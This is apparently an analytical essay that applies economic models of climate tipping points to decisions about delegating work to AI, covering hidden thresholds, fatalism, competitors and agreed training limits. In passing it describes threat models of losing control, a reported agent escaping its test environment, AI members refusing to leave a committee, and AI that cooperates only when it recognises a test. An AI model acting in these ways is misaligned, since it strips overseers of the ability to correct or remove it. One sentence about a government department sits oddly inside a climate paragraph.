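*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) combined a feedback threshold, a carbon-sink threshold and a third that makes damage rise faster with temperature. Including all three raised the recommended carbon tax for 2015 from $5.70 to $11 and lowered peak warming under the best policy by about 1 degree. The tax increase exceeded the sum of the increases from each threshold alone by 5 percent in 2015 and 30 percent in 2050. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also found that including the three thresholds nearly doubled the tax and raised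 the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent.

The starting price of $5.70 is lower than the earlier model's $10 partly because Lemoine and Traeger removed DICE's rough allowance for catastrophes, which was spread smoothly over all temperatures, before adding explicit thresholds. The $11 they ended up with is only slightly more than the earlier model gave with no threshold. Checking whether an existing charge already covers a threshold before adding another helps avoid counting the same risk twice.

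The best-known large estimate comes from Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*. They modelled five events, including the collapse of a major Atlantic current and the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and estimated the likelihood of each from a survey of experts. Including these events raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 a tonne, nearly eightfold. The best policy ended carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by 2050 and cut the chance of any event by 2100 from 46 to 11 percent.

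Much of that increase came from how the model values the future. DICE ties people's dislike of risk to their dislike of uneven consumption over time. Cai and colleagues separated the two and chose values they considered more realistic. With DICE's preferences, the five events raised the price only from $15 to $28. Making the planner more willing to accept lower consumption now for higher consumption later raised it to $104, and extra risk aversion added the last $12. Without the five events, the new preferences gave a price of $36. The eightfold increase therefore reflects a change in the planner's preferences as well as the addition of tipping points.

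Interactions between the five events added little to the tax on average, raising it from $109 to $116, but they had a large effect once one of the events had occurred. The tax usually falls after an event, because people can no longer prevent it. But the loss of the Greenland ice sheet raises the tax sharply, because it makes the collapse of the Atlantic current more likely. If one government department becomes unable to work without AI, others that rely on its staff may similarly need to be more careful.

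*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* combines the eight tipping points that economists had studied and finds a smaller central increase, about 25 percent, with roughly a 10 percent chance that the true increase is more than 100 percent. The table compares prices with and without tipping points under the same preferences. The prices apply to different years, so only the last column is comparable.

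| Source | What could happen | Without (per tonne of CO₂) | With (per tonne of CO₂) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* | Eight tipping points | – | – | 1.25 |
| Lemoine and Traeger | One threshold, strongest versions | $10 | $13.50–14 | about 1.4 |
| Lontzek and colleagues | One event, main case | $10 | $15 | 1.5 |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Three thresholds | $5.70 | $11 | 1.9 |
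| Cai and colleagues | Five events, DICE preferences | $15 | $28 | 1.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | Five events, their preferences | $36 | $116 | 3.2 |

More extreme assumptions would widen the range. Lontzek and colleagues found that doubling the final damage roughly doubled the added tax, and that a fast, severe event more than tripled the total tax. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), the most pessimistic assumptions about tipping gave $568 per tonne of carbon, or about $155 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and much stronger risk aversion raised that to about $223. Cai and colleagues call their damage figures the "most problematic and debatable part" of their inputs, because scientists and economists have produced so few estimates.

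Newer work hasn't settled the size of the effect. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of the field, still cites the eightfold result for five events. It also reports that adding uncertainty about economic growth to a possible tipping point did not raise the carbon price further, although each raised it separately. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) found that a tax based on total past emissions gained only a limited benefit from also responding to tipping points and to the carbon intensity of the economy. If that holds more widely, a simple rule may provide most of the benefit even when its designers can't agree on the best price.

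### What carries over to AI

Both channels apply to AI, because any step towards an unknown, irreversible threshold can change the chance of crossing it, and the step's results can be different after a crossing. As in the climate models, the best policy should be sensitive chiefly to the size of the loss, the prior and the discount rate.

A 40 percent increase in the carbon tax is meaningful because ordinary climate damage already justifies a tax of about $10. Nobody has calculated a corresponding charge for the ordinary harm from delegating decisions to AI, and if that charge were close to zero, raising it by 40 percent would add almost nothing. It makes more sense to estimate the extra charge for tipping risk directly, in money per unit of delegation, than as a percentage.

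The loss from handing decisions to AI could be much larger than the losses in the climate models. Tipping reduces world output by a tenth in Lontzek and colleagues' main case, and by 38 percent in Cai and colleagues' model if all five events happen. Permanently losing control over a society's institutions could destroy most of what its members value about the future. But for a company that loses the ability to settle claims by hand, the loss may be a few years of expensive rebuilding, and even a 25 percent increase in caution might be too much.

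Speed matters because the climate results depend on the chance of crossing a threshold being about 1 percent a year or less. An organisation that moves a third of its decisions to AI in one year may face a much larger chance. The differential welfare impact is proportional to that chance, so although Lemoine and Traeger found it negligible, it could become important here. A charge that starts low and rises over a century would also come too late.

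The biggest difference between the climate and AI cases may be what people can do after crossing a threshold. Lemoine and Traeger's policymaker stays in charge and immediately adopts the best policy for the new climate, which limits the loss. That assumption is reasonable for a company that has lost its engineers, since it can still hire new ones. It fails for the kind of crossing that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people lose the power to change policy at all. V₁ would then have to be the value of a world that nobody can repair, and the case for stopping early would be much stronger than any of these carbon taxes implies.

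## Allowing for a crossing that goes unnoticed

The insurer could stay at 50 without worry because it would have noticed a crossing at once. Real organisations may not know for years that they have crossed a threshold. Suppose a hospital stops training people to read scans without AI, and this makes the loss of that skill permanent. Patients would notice nothing until the AI's supplier closed or the AI misread images from a new scanner, perhaps fifteen years later. Until then, every annual report would show fast and accurate readings.

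Liski and Salanié compare this situation to skating on thin ice. The skater crosses the threshold when the ice first cracks, but the ice still holds. It breaks after a *delay*, and the harm depends on how far the skater is from the shore by then. In their model nobody sees the crack, so even before any harm appears, a planner has to allow for a *legacy*, the probability that past actions have already crossed the threshold.

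### What quiet years are worth

Suppose the insurer has just jumped from 20 to 50. It still thinks that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100, so the legacy is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. If there was a crossing, the harm is equally likely to appear in any year from now on, after m years on average. After t years without harm, the legacy is

π = F × e^(−t/m) / (1 − F + F × e^(−t/m)),

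where F is the 37.5 percent. The top line is the chance that the insurer crossed the threshold and the harm has stayed hidden so far. The bottom line adds the chance that it never crossed.

| Quiet years since the jump | Legacy, mean delay 20 years | Legacy, mean delay 2 years | Legacy, delay of exactly 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 4.7% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.4% | 37.5% |
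| 20 | 18% | almost 0 | 0% |

Five years without visible harm almost rule out a crossing if harm usually follows within two years, but they are only weak evidence against one if it usually takes twenty. The last column shows that the pattern of the delay matters as well as its average length. If the harm will come when a particular group of experts retires in twenty years, nineteen years without harm are no evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

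The insurer may not know the mean delay either. If it thinks 2 and 20 years are equally likely, ten quiet years reduce the legacy to about 16 percent, nearly all of it from the 20-year case. A good record therefore rules out crossings with short delays first. The insurer can't learn even this much if a bad path can look like a good one indefinitely, as in some of EleutherAI's simulations.

Two organisations can also have the same delegation level and the same clean record but different legacies. If the mean delay is 20 years, an insurer that climbed from 20 to 50 at one point a year would have a legacy of 24 percent on reaching 50, because a crossing during its early steps would have had decades to cause visible harm. The slow climb makes the absence of harm more informative, although it doesn't make a crossing less likely.

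Most delegation to AI is recent, so the absence of visible harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an organisation's delegation level doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old. If a crossing takes 20 years on average to show, one that happened in that half would have had less than a 5 percent chance of showing by now. Dean Ball pointed out that AI has caused less disempowerment than many people expected, but this is better evidence about the steps people took five years ago than about those they took last year.

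Better AI may also lengthen the delay before anyone notices a crossing. A company whose agents fail once a decade may wait ten years to learn whether its staff can manage without them, which monthly failures would soon reveal. Park and colleagues argue that people become most vulnerable in the long run when AI is perfectly reliable, and they recommend "fire drills" in which people work without it. A drill could reveal a crossing long before a real failure did.

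### How delay alone weakens caution

Harm that arrives later counts for less in present value. If r is the discount rate, a delay with a mean of m years multiplies the loss by

d = 1/(1 + r × m).

At a rate of 5 percent and a mean delay of 20 years, d is one half, so the insurer should count a loss of 1,000 million as 500 million. If it knew it had not yet crossed the threshold, its stopping level would rise from 50 to about 65. With a mean delay of 2 years, it would rise only to 52.

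The threshold is no safer than before, and the higher stopping level comes entirely from caring less about the future. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the same 20-year delay discounts the loss by only a sixth instead of half. Someone who gives people in 2060 the same weight as people today would not discount the loss at all.

### When it pays to press on

The insurer can't be certain that it hasn't crossed, so it has two dangers to weigh. The next unit of delegation might cause a crossing. If a crossing has already happened, the next unit might instead make the coming harm worse. Liski and Salanié begin with the two extreme cases. In the notation used for the insurer, a planner who knows that there has been no crossing should stop where

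W′(Q) = d × h(Q) × D(Q),

which is the earlier rule with the loss discounted for delay. A planner who knows that a crossing has happened should aim for the level where

W′(Q) = d × D′(Q).

Here D′(Q) is the amount that one more unit of delegation adds to the loss when the harm arrives. The hazard no longer matters, because nobody can cross the same threshold twice. Someone who doesn't know which case applies, and for whom it is right to keep climbing before stopping, should weight the two costs by the legacy π:

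W′(Q) = d × [(1 − π) × h(Q) × D(Q) + π × D′(Q)].

Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers planners who start with a low stock and can do little to soften the harm, so that their best level would be higher if they knew they had crossed the threshold than if they knew they were safe. Such planners should increase the stock, never reduce it, and stop between those two levels. The larger the legacy when they stop, the higher the stopping level. If the harm is probably coming anyway and holding back wouldn't reduce it much, they may as well enjoy the benefits first. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

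The effect can be large. Suppose the harm costs the insurer 1,000 million regardless of its delegation level at the time, so that D′ is zero, and the mean delay is 20 years. If the insurer can add only one point a year, it should stop at about 73, where the legacy is 40 percent. If it can move as fast as it likes, it should go straight to 84, despite an 80 percent chance of crossing the threshold. The faster insurer has had no time to learn whether its earlier steps were safe. It may already have crossed the threshold, so it treats each further step as less dangerous.

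In Liski and Salanié's pandemic example, the stock is the number of infected people, and the health system collapses some time after infections pass an unknown level. A planner who cares a lot about economic activity would let infections rise to 300 if no collapse were possible, to 110 if one were certain to come, and to 50 if she knew that none had been triggered yet. Starting from 32, she should eventually accept more infections if cases grew quickly before she took charge, because fast growth leaves a larger legacy.

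They also treat climate policy as a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions that will eventually lead to catastrophe if exceeded. Suppose that emitting another tonne is worth more than the discounted damage it would add to a catastrophe already on its way. If the legacy is below a critical value, the planner should emit at the maximum rate up to a limited total and then stop. Above that value, she should never stop, even though this makes the catastrophe certain. A small change in belief about the past can therefore switch the best policy from stopping at a limited total to never stopping.

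### Retreating, waiting and returning

If a lower level of delegation would make the harm much milder, a larger legacy calls for more caution. Liski and Salanié's second theorem covers planners whose best level of delegation is lower if they are certain a crossing has occurred than if they are certain they are safe. If the legacy is large enough, they should cut back, wait, and later return. This usually requires that the loss grows steeply with the stock.

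Suppose the insurer would lose 100 million for each unit of delegation still in place when the harm arrives, or 5,000 million at 50. Starting from 20, it should have raised delegation to no more than about 34, but an impatient manager has just raised it to 50, and the legacy is 37.5 percent. Lowering delegation can't undo a crossing, but it can reduce the loss. If the mean delay is 20 years and changing the level costs nothing, the insurer should drop to about 32 at once.

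This gives up about 21 million a year in benefits, but it reduces the possible loss by more than a third. The insurer can return to 40 after five quiet years and to 50 after about twelve. By then the legacy is 25 percent, too small to justify continuing to give up the benefits. The insurer should stay at 50 for good, because going higher would risk a new crossing.

In the earlier case, with no delay, an insurer that had gone too far had no reason to turn back, because it knew that its level was safe. With a delay, turning back makes sense for a while, and an insurer with a larger legacy should retreat further and for longer. The legacy does not affect the level at which the insurer ends up.

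In the pandemic version, a planner who puts more weight on preventing deaths takes over when 230 people are infected. She should impose a complete lockdown, relax it gradually if the health system holds, and eventually let infections return to 230. In the carbon-budget version, the planner should first remove carbon from the air, then emit until the total returns to its old maximum, and then stop. The total budget is the same as if she had stayed at that maximum from the start.

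Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about legacy could explain why Sweden imposed milder Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, which resembles fatalism. Excess deaths over three years were similar in the three countries. But the same model also recommends a strict lockdown for a planner who has a large legacy and thinks fewer infections would soften a collapse. Finland's strictness could therefore reflect either a low or a high legacy, so the comparison doesn't test the theory.

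### Why survival can make people more careful

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a case where nobody can soften the harm. Each action brings a benefit and adds permanently to a stock. Once the stock passes an unknown level, the chance of a catastrophe in each period jumps from zero to a fixed value, and a catastrophe ends all benefits. The decision-maker sees only whether the catastrophe has happened.

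Three effects determine how boldly she should act. The *irreversibility effect* makes her hold back because passing the threshold is permanent, and it would apply even if she knew where the threshold was. Under the *pseudo-learning effect*, the longer she goes without a catastrophe, the more she believes that the threshold is still ahead, so she has more to protect and becomes more careful. The *end-of-support effect* appears when the stock nears the highest level at which the threshold could be. By then she is almost sure that she has passed it, so she sees little left to protect and takes larger risks.

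In one example, there is a 90 percent chance that a decision-maker passed the threshold before she began and a 10 percent chance that it lies at a stock of 10. She would choose an action of size 2 if she ignored the future, and would start at 0.59 if she knew that the threshold was at 10. She starts at 1.85. She becomes more cautious as periods pass without a catastrophe, although most people would expect a good record to make her bolder. After about five such periods, the chance that she has already passed the threshold is down to 6 percent, and from then on she acts more cautiously than someone who knew it was at 10.

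In this example, risk-taking increases near the end by only about one part in a million. But if the prior spreads smoothly up to a highest possible level, her caution disappears completely as she reaches that level. How reckless she becomes therefore depends on the shape of the prior near its top, which is usually the part people know least about.

Guillouet and Martimort's decision-maker also differs from the insurer in that she gains only by adding to the stock, like the person eating the cake, so she always eventually passes every level where the threshold could be. Delegation is more like the aquifer, so the lesson about survival applies to AI more readily than the final burst of risk-taking does.

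### Models without a memory

Many economists leave out the history altogether. In *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, Clarke and Reed (1994) make the risk of a catastrophe depend on the current level of pollution, whether that level is a new record or has lasted fifty years. Liski and Salanié compare a system of this kind to a machine that may break down under pressure. Years without a breakdown don't make the machine any safer, but reducing the pressure immediately makes a breakdown less likely. In Liski and Salanié's own model, cutting back can't make a catastrophe less likely and only reduces the harm.

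Such models can recommend more caution or less. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, show why, using a fishery that may suddenly change for the worse:

| What the change does | Chance of the change is fixed | Chance rises as fish become scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the fish stock | Catch more | Could go either way |
| Makes the remaining fish grow more slowly | No change | Catch less |

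A fixed chance of losing all the fish works like a higher discount rate. If the manager discounts at 5 percent and the stock has a 2 percent chance of vanishing each year, she should manage it as if she discounted at 7 percent, because fish left in the sea may not be there later. If the fish survive the change, they keep their value, so she no longer has this reason to catch them sooner. Polasky and colleagues acknowledge that their manager can't learn about the risk from experience.

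De Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, find the same contrast for pollution. People have a reason to use up everything of value before an event that would destroy it, but they have a reason to pollute less from the start if the event would make existing pollution more harmful. If the chance of such an event rises steeply with pollution, emissions before it should be even lower than emissions after it. When the model also allows investment in protection against the damage, such as the dikes in the Netherlands, the best level of emissions rises even before anyone builds that protection. An organisation with a good recovery plan could likewise justify delegating somewhat more to AI.

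One account of losing control over AI fits these models better than it fits a hidden threshold. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if there is a trigger, such as a malfunction or a conflict between the system's goals and what people intended. They conclude that a loss of control would probably follow eventually.

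That conclusion depends on how often triggers occur, which they don't estimate. If the chance of a trigger is 2 percent a year, the chance of losing control is 64 percent within fifty years but only 18 percent within ten. As long as people can still withdraw the system's access, they can also remove the danger that a trigger would set off, which nobody could do for a melting ice sheet.

### Which losses of control people could soften

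The choice between pressing on and pulling back depends on whether taking decisions back from AI would make later harm milder. Liski and Salanié's test starts from the level of delegation that would be best if a crossing were certain. The case for pulling back applies if going one unit lower would reduce the loss by a larger percentage than the hazard at that level. If the hazard is 2 percent, for example, taking back one unit has to reduce the loss by more than 2 percent.

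If a crossing goes unnoticed, the harm likely depends on how much AI controls when it goes wrong. An AI that approves every loan at a bank can do more damage than one that approves a third of them. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a project where one AI incident can set off others and managers can switch between full delegation and decisions made jointly with a person. Full delegation is cheaper, but human help limits the spread of incidents. According to the paper, human intervention could be much less effective if it comes late. Intervention also can't recall payments the AI has already made. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether trading, insurance and fraud decisions become irreversible before anyone has really reviewed them.

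The harm from lost expertise can be softened, but perhaps only for a while. Suppose the tax office that dismissed its assessors takes back a tenth of its returns from AI this year. It can hire former assessors to teach new ones, and if its AI supplier fails in 2040, it will have people who know the work. If it waits fifteen years to do this, most of the former assessors will have retired or died. In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner can soften the harm at any time before it arrives. The tax office may lose that chance before the harm arrives, so it has more reason to act early and less reason to wait for evidence.

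People can't pull back after a crossing that removes their power to do so. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a review of ways to lose control over AI, includes accounts in which weaknesses build up until a trigger point. It also distinguishes AI that actively undermines human control from people who simply stop exercising it. People who have only stopped exercising control can start again, which would probably make the harm milder. But if AI systems hold the deciding votes and refuse to give them up, people can't retreat, and the first theorem's conditions are closer to being met.

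A committee can test whether its AI members will give up their seats by voting to remove them, whereas people can't test whether an ice sheet has tipped by cooling the planet for a week. If the AI members leave, the committee knows it can still remove them this way. If they stay, it has discovered the crossing early and may have time to use other means, such as going to court or cutting off the electricity. A successful test is weaker evidence if an AI could recognise it as a test and cooperate only then.

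### Whether it is too late for restraint

Some people may think that society has already gone too far with AI for restraint to matter. Kokotajlo addresses this worry in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes*. He argues that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to do much about it, which could be years before any AI visibly holds power. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win a political fight to slow them down. He adds that a gradual loss of control may have begun years ago. He therefore recommends planning around the earlier date, not giving up.

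The first theorem shows that it can be rational to take the fatalist's view that we may as well have the benefits, since the crossing has probably happened, but only if the legacy is large and pulling back would do little to soften the harm. The legacy required depends on the loss. For the insurer at 50, with a mean delay of 20 years and a loss that doesn't depend on the delegation level, one more unit brings a gain of 20 million. That unit is worthwhile only if the legacy is at least 80 percent when a crossing costs 10,000 million, or at least 98 percent when it costs 100,000 million.

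Someone who is 90 percent sure that it is too late should still refuse the next step in handing decisions to AI if the loss is big enough, because there is a 10 percent chance that something can still be saved. The people most worried about AI usually believe the loss would be enormous, so fatalism makes sense for them only if they are almost certain that the threshold has been crossed, and they are unlikely to be that certain. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a high estimated probability of permanent loss does not establish that the loss has happened.

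The argument also favours organisations that hurry. The faster an organisation delegates, the larger its legacy, and the more easily its managers can say that holding back is pointless. They renew this excuse by continuing to delegate. If they stopped, it would gradually weaken, because each year without trouble would make an earlier crossing less likely.

Even if a country were certain it had crossed a threshold, it would lose the reason for restraint only at that one. A country that can no longer assess taxes without AI still has good reason to keep human judges and police officers. It may have more reason than before, since it now depends on them to deal with the consequences of the first mistake.

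## Allowing for competitors who share the threshold

The insurer could stop at 50 because no one else could raise the delegation level. Now suppose that four insurers hire their human claims assessors from the same few training colleges. As the four hand more claims to AI, the colleges lose students, and beyond some unknown total they close for good. The delegation level now covers all four insurers' claims together. As before, the level is 20, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100, and crossing it costs 1,000 million. An insurer that delegates one more unit keeps the whole gain, but the four split the loss equally, so crossing the threshold costs each of them 250 million.

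At 50, the next unit is worth 20 million to the insurer that takes it, and it adds an expected loss of 20 million for the four together. That insurer bears only 5 million of the expected loss, so it goes ahead. Its gain and its share of the expected loss become equal at 75, where both are 10 million. The four therefore stop at 75 instead of 50, and the chance of crossing on the way rises from 37.5 to about 69 percent. With n insurers the stopping level is

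Q* = 100 − √(2,500/n).

| Insurers sharing the loss | Stopping level | Chance of crossing | Expected value for all together (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 37.5% | 990 |
| 2 | about 65 | 56% | 942 |
| 4 | 75 | 69% | 860 |
| 10 | about 84 | 80% | 764 |
| 20 | about 89 | 86% | 711 |

Staying at 20 is worth 720 million, so twenty insurers would end up worse off than if none had delegated more, even though they all understand the risk.

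This simplification leaves out customers who move to whichever insurer cuts its prices first, which would give each insurer a reason to hurry, and anything the insurers might do to punish or reward one another over the years. It also assumes the insurers are equals. If one insurer bore half the loss and several small ones bore the rest, the large one would want to stop at about 65, but the small ones would carry on, so the insurer with the least to lose would decide how far they all go.

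One remedy is to make whoever crosses the threshold bear the cost, a case Chen (2020) studies. For the four insurers, this would bring the stopping level back to 50, because the insurer taking the next unit would face the full expected loss of 20 million. But an insurer with assets of only 300 million can't pay more than that, so it would go on to about 73. A court would also have to work out whose step caused the crossing, which may be impossible if the harm appears twenty years later and all four have been delegating in the meantime.

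### Cooperation in the laboratory

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment on how people behave when they share a threshold. In groups of ten, 500 students played a game in which they bought poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average, or 15 per player. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made pledges they were free to break.

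If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the others each buy 15 chips, a player who skips her last chip saves €1 but loses €15, so she is better off buying it. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 140 to 160, one more chip improves the chance of safety by only 1 in 20, which is worth 75 cents to the player who buys it. She also gets 5 cents back, for a total of 80 cents. She therefore has no selfish reason to spend €1 on the chip, even though it is worth €8 to the group. By this reasoning, cooperation should hold as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15.8 chips.

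| Where the threshold may lie | Worth of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain, one with a 7% chance | 18% |

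Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. Barrett (2013) had described the theory behind the upper rows in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writing that "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold is known, the threat of catastrophe deters cheating without anyone having to impose a punishment. When the threshold is uncertain, cheating makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely, so the threat no longer deters anyone.

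The four insurers face the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 60 on average and they have reached the bottom of the range where it might lie. A single insurer would stop there if the range was no wider than about 39 to 81, but four insurers sharing the loss would stop only if it was no wider than about 53 to 67. Research that shows rivals more precisely where the danger is can therefore also make them cooperate, but only if it narrows the range enough. In the experiment, players did no better at avoiding the loss when the range was 135 to 165 than when it was 100 to 200. According to Climate Central, Barrett thought the uncertainty would have to fall to nearly zero, which he believed could never happen for the climate. But four groups succeeded when the range was 145 to 155, which suggests that the requirement is a little less strict.

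*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an earlier experiment that tested two kinds of uncertainty separately. Cooperation collapsed when participants did not know where the threshold lay, but suffered little when they did not know how bad the loss would be. For a single insurer, by contrast, the size of the loss is often what people most need to agree on. AI companies could perhaps cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a loss of control would be, but would find it much harder if they had no idea how close it was.

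For AI, nobody even knows how likely each possible threshold is, and this seems to make cooperation harder still. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports an experiment in which groups without this information had even more trouble cooperating than groups that knew the odds. Groups did better when members showed early on that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. The paper also reviews experiments on shared resources, in which people who were less sure how much there was tended to overestimate it and take too much.

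Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed more than groups facing no threshold, though not enough to be safe. Fear of an unknown threshold can therefore produce some restraint among rivals. The students made their real decision only once and were all in the same position. AI companies and governments deal with one another for years and can react to what the others do, which should help them cooperate, but they also differ far more in what they stand to gain or lose.

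### When fear is enough

Diekert shows that rivals can sometimes hold back without an agreement, even if they don't know where the threshold is. If the users of a shared resource value the amount they know to be safe highly enough, none of them wants to risk it by using more as long as the others don't. Staying within that amount is then also best for the group. The less valuable the safe amount is, the further they go beyond it. If its value is low enough, they use up the resource at once.

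The insurers' numbers follow a similar pattern. At 20, an insurer will hold back only if crossing the threshold would cost it more than 2,560 million. At 60 the figure falls to 640 million, and at 90 to 40 million. Fear therefore restrains rivals best when they already have a lot to lose and little more to gain. AI companies that expect most of their profits to come from future systems are closer to the insurer at 20.

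Whether a party holds back also depends on what it expects the others to do. If an insurer believes that the other three are about to delegate everything, its own restraint will not save the colleges, and it does better to take as much of the gain as it can first. A credible assurance that the others will stop can therefore change its behaviour even if it learns nothing new about the threshold.

### Agreed limits on AI

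Altman and Brockman try to provide such an assurance by proposing shared limits on superintelligence. They argue that without common rules, careful labs will fall behind. By OpenAI's own account, which Constantin reports, an agent escaped from its test environment in September, and the company responded by halting the training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Improvement in safety methods would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

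Labs also need a common measure to tell who has reached a limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Pretraining loss, a closely related measure, tracks the same thing during the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

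Pachocki expects major new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. If labs knew that a point of no return lay in such a narrow range, they might stop short of it without a treaty. But he predicts new capabilities there, not irreversible change, and he adds, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

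Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss makes a poor limit by itself (details reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The first is that loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

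Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. His third is that a limit on the first stage would push labs to do more in the second, where he sees a greater risk that models will stop doing what people intend. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

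Labs would also have to settle smaller questions of measurement. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct.

### Whether an agreed limit works like a known threshold

With an agreed limit, everyone knows where to stop, but overstepping it is no more dangerous than before. If the four insurers agree to stop at 50, the next unit still brings the insurer that takes it 20 million and costs that insurer 5 million in expected losses. Removing the temptation would require a charge of at least 15 million for that unit, or 30 million if a breach had only an even chance of being detected. With such a charge, the limit begins to work like the known threshold in the laboratory, because whoever passes it reliably bears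 a cost.

The penalty has to grow with the size of the breach, because a one-off fine would not deter a large one. Suppose the fine is 20 million and one insurer goes straight from 50 to 75. Allowing for its share of the risk, the insurer gains about 167 million before the fine, so it still profits after paying. The other three insurers bear an expected loss of 375 million between them.

Countries agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 that warming should stay below 2 degrees, but they set no penalties, and greenhouse gas concentrations kept rising. Barrett and Dannenberg, who note that the real threshold is uncertain, contrast this agreement with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which used trade restrictions to enforce its terms. OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, so nothing in it would make a limit binding.

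An enforced limit doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. For the four insurers, any limit between about 29 and 75 has a higher expected value than the 860 million from letting them compete. A limit of 40 or 60 would be almost as good as one of 50. Spending years deciding between 45 and 55 would therefore be a mistake if the insurers kept delegating in the meantime.

A limit could still do harm if people mistook it for a safe level. Suppose that regulators set it at 90 and the insurers assume that everything below 90 is harmless. They go to 90, with an 87.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold on the way. Their expected value falls to 697 million, less than if they had stayed at 20. Without the limit, they would have stopped at 75 out of fear of the threshold. An agreed limit on AI should therefore state clearly that it is a guess about where danger begins, and that a lab below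 it may still have reason to stop.

Gaming the limit has the same effect as setting it too high, except that outsiders don't know by how much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. They expect auditors to catch anything that crude, but subtler tricks may be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in how a lab trains its models. A lab that suspects its rivals of cheating would also have less reason to keep to the limit.

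A limit can also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. Larsen and colleagues point out that labs would go on finding better training methods they weren't allowed to use. A rival could steal these methods while the limit held, and if it ended or one lab broke it, progress could catch up very quickly. In the insurers' case, the plans for going from 50 to 75 in a week would already be in place. The temptation to break the agreement would grow, and there would be less time to notice any harm. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict the search for better methods too. They still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would give labs more time and they could improve it later.

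Even a perfect limit on AI ability would not restrict delegation, since a hospital could still dismiss all its human experts and rely on an AI system well below the limit. But if better AI lowers the threshold, as it lowers the boundary in Huang and Vishnoi's model, the limit would at least slow the threshold's fall.

### If a less careful rival takes the step

A competitor that holds back alone may achieve nothing. If the other insurers will go to 75 anyway, an insurer that stays out forgoes its share of the gains and still bears a quarter of the loss. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, so it matters who builds it and how.

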